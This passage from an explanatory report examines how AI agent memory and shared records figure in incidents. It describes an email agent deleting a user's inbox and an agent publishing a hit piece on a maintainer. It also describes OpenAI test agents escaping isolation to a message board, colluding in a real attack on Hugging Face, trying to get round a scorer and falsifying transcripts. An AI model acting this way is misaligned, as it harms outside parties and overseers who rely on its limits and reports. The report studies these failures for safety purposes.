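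The accounts also differ on the damage. The agent reported trashing and archiving hundreds of emails. A speaker quoted in Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026) said the agent had deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. All the accounts depend on what Yue posted.

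Afterwards the agent saved a "hard rule" in its memory to show its plan and get approval before acting. A saved rule, whether a line in a text file or a typed entry, is more likely to survive the next compaction than an instruction in the conversation, but the model can still fail to follow it. If Yue had given the agent access without permission to delete or archive anything, the inbox would have been safe whatever the agent remembered.

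Experimenters could also be misled by results like the weeks of success on the test inbox. A test with a short history may never trigger compaction, so an agent can pass it repeatedly and still fail when the history grows.

### A file whose history nobody kept

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a Python charting library. After a maintainer rejected the code, a long personal attack on the maintainer appeared on the agent's blog. The maintainer describes the case in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack.

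The agent's character came from SOUL.md, a flat file that included an invitation for the agent to update it. The file contained combative lines such as "Don't stand down". The operator did not know when that line and another about free speech were added or changed, so the maintainer could not tell whether the operator or the agent had written them.

The maintainer estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person had posed as an agent. These are one person's judgements, based on writing style, timing and public GitHub activity, because no other activity logs were available.

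If the operator had kept SOUL.md in git, with separate accounts for the operator and the agent, its history could have shown who added each line and when. Only a log of the operator's messages to the agent could have shown whether the operator had privately asked for the attack.

### A record that agents made for themselves

The largest case involves a shared memory that no person designed. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, many of which turned out to be impossible. This was an internal test rather than a deployed product, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a message board. About 700 then carried out a real attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the benchmark scored their work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,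 reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened.

The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July:

| Type of content | Number, 7–13 July |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

The messages were plain text, but the agents soon adopted conventions for marking each message's type, sender and recipient, in effect adding fields to the record. Nothing enforced these fields, so any agent could post under another's name.

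The board let agents build on one another's work. About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived that had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and the newcomer learned from them that it did not need to inspect certain code again. It then became a coordinator, sending roughly 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to the newcomer.

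Agents also named owners for pieces of work and posted holds and vetoes to avoid interfering with each other. When one owner stopped responding and a shared file disappeared, another agent looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file. These practices sometimes failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, and another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a hold.

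Newcomers quickly joined the attack on Hugging Face, and more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time soon took part. Their reasoning shows that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help the group. Their training may explain this as much as the record does, since an OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

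A recorded promise could also put pressure on an agent. One agent agreed to an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, then tried to delay. Another agent replied "please honor commit", and the first apparently went ahead. In *Sticky Collusion*, past agreements and reasons similarly helped keep some pairs of agents colluding.

### Errors, provenance and inheritance on the board

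After reading the paper about ExploitGym, the agents concluded that a scorer would examine how they had obtained their answers, and they spent days trying to get round this check. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such scorer. The founder passed the false belief to its successor, which organised much of the group's work around it. Agents could also have drawn the same conclusion directly from the paper, so the board may explain only part of the belief's spread.

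Some agents also wrongly claimed that a shortage of memory was causing their working environments to restart, but the group dropped the theory after others posted counterexamples. Agents could observe further restarts but not the scorer. This fits the finding by Jiang and colleagues that a wrong value does the most harm when nothing else in the memory contradicts it.

On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began adding cryptographic signatures, which let a reader check that a message came from the holder of a particular key. At least 19 agents published keys, and they posted 429 signed messages by the end of that day. One agent acted on a signature without checking it.

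Signatures, a form of provenance, in this case helped agents that were working together against the rules. Strong provenance in a project record could help auditors establish who wrote each entry, but it could also help colluding agents decide whose instructions to trust.

The case also offers some evidence that erasing a shared memory may not stop collusion. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, when it replaced the system that held the board. It restarted the tests the next day, and by the end of 8 July the new agents had created two more boards. Cahyono's pairs also often returned to collusion after a memory wipe if the reward still favoured it. But OpenAI says agents had used such boards in training since May, so the habit may have been in the model's weights, which erasing a board does not change.

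After 13 July, a later group of agents found the main board and adopted its method of signing messages. They had not helped invent it, so this is a direct observation of a practice passing to newcomers through a record, which Cahyono's experiment did not test. The episode fell outside the period that Wijk and colleagues investigated, and they did not study how the later agents used it.

### How investigators reconstructed events

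Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their main sources were:

| Source | What it contained | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the message board | 1.2 million entries, mostly pieces of files | Some communication took place elsewhere |
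| Transcripts of about 1,300 agents | Actions and written reasoning | Most lacked a small part of the agent's activity; individual actions had no recorded times |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | How OpenAI had collected the data, and what its staff had observed | Investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves |

Agents left one another messages on the board, and the investigators traced these to the agents that had written and read them. The transcripts showed how the agents reacted and what they did next. To check for missing transcripts, the investigators searched for the action that had produced each of 100 randomly chosen messages. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

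Even with both sources, the record was hard to interpret. The investigators at first thought the label "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent. They found no case of an agent successfully deleting or editing a message on the board, but could not rule it out. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined, although all the cases the investigators found were small.

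There was far too much material for three people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 of computing credit and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. They made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators saw no sign that their own agents had lied, but were not confident they would have detected it.

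Their independence was also limited. OpenAI set the period under investigation, supplied the data and computing credit, and could remove confidential information from the report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and state that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also disclose that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

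The investigation shows that people can reconstruct collusion from a shared record when they also have the agents' transcripts, but not that they would notice it in time. The agents had used the main board for almost five days before Hugging Face shut them out.

### What the cases cannot settle about structure

Memory failed in similar ways in the cases and the experiments. Content from Unit 42's hostile web page entered memory through a session summary, one of the channels in MPBench, and affected a later session, as attacks did in MemoryDojo. The cases also provide evidence that businesses are already trying to poison memories and that agents can build a shared memory without being given one. They don't provide rates that can be compared with the experimental ones.

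None of them compares memory formats either:

| Case | Memory involved | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's links | Saved facts in several assistants | The same links and users, with confirmation before storage |
| Cisco's demonstration | Flat memory files | The same script against a typed record, with the same and with stricter file permissions |
| Unit 42's demonstration | Summary divided into topics | The same page against a plain summary and one with source checks |
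| Yue's inbox | Conversation history shortened by compaction | The same inbox with the instruction kept in a file or a typed entry |
| OpenAI's message board | Shared messages with informal fields | The same agents and tasks without a board, or with unlabelled messages |

Incident counts alone would not show whether flat files or structured records have more incidents per project. If people reported 20 incidents among a million projects with flat files and one among 10,000 projects with structured records, flat files would account for nearly all the incidents, but the rate would be five times higher for structured records (10 per 100,000 projects, against 2). Nobody has published the real numbers of projects. The number of incidents is also uncertain, because an organisation with better records may notice and report more of its failures.

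Replaying a failure would come closer to an experiment. If a company had saved an agent's files and context from just before the failure, researchers could rerun the session many times in an isolated copy of the system, storing the same information in a flat file for half the runs and in typed entries for the other half. In Yue's case, they could also restore the lost instruction and see whether the agent still cleared the inbox.
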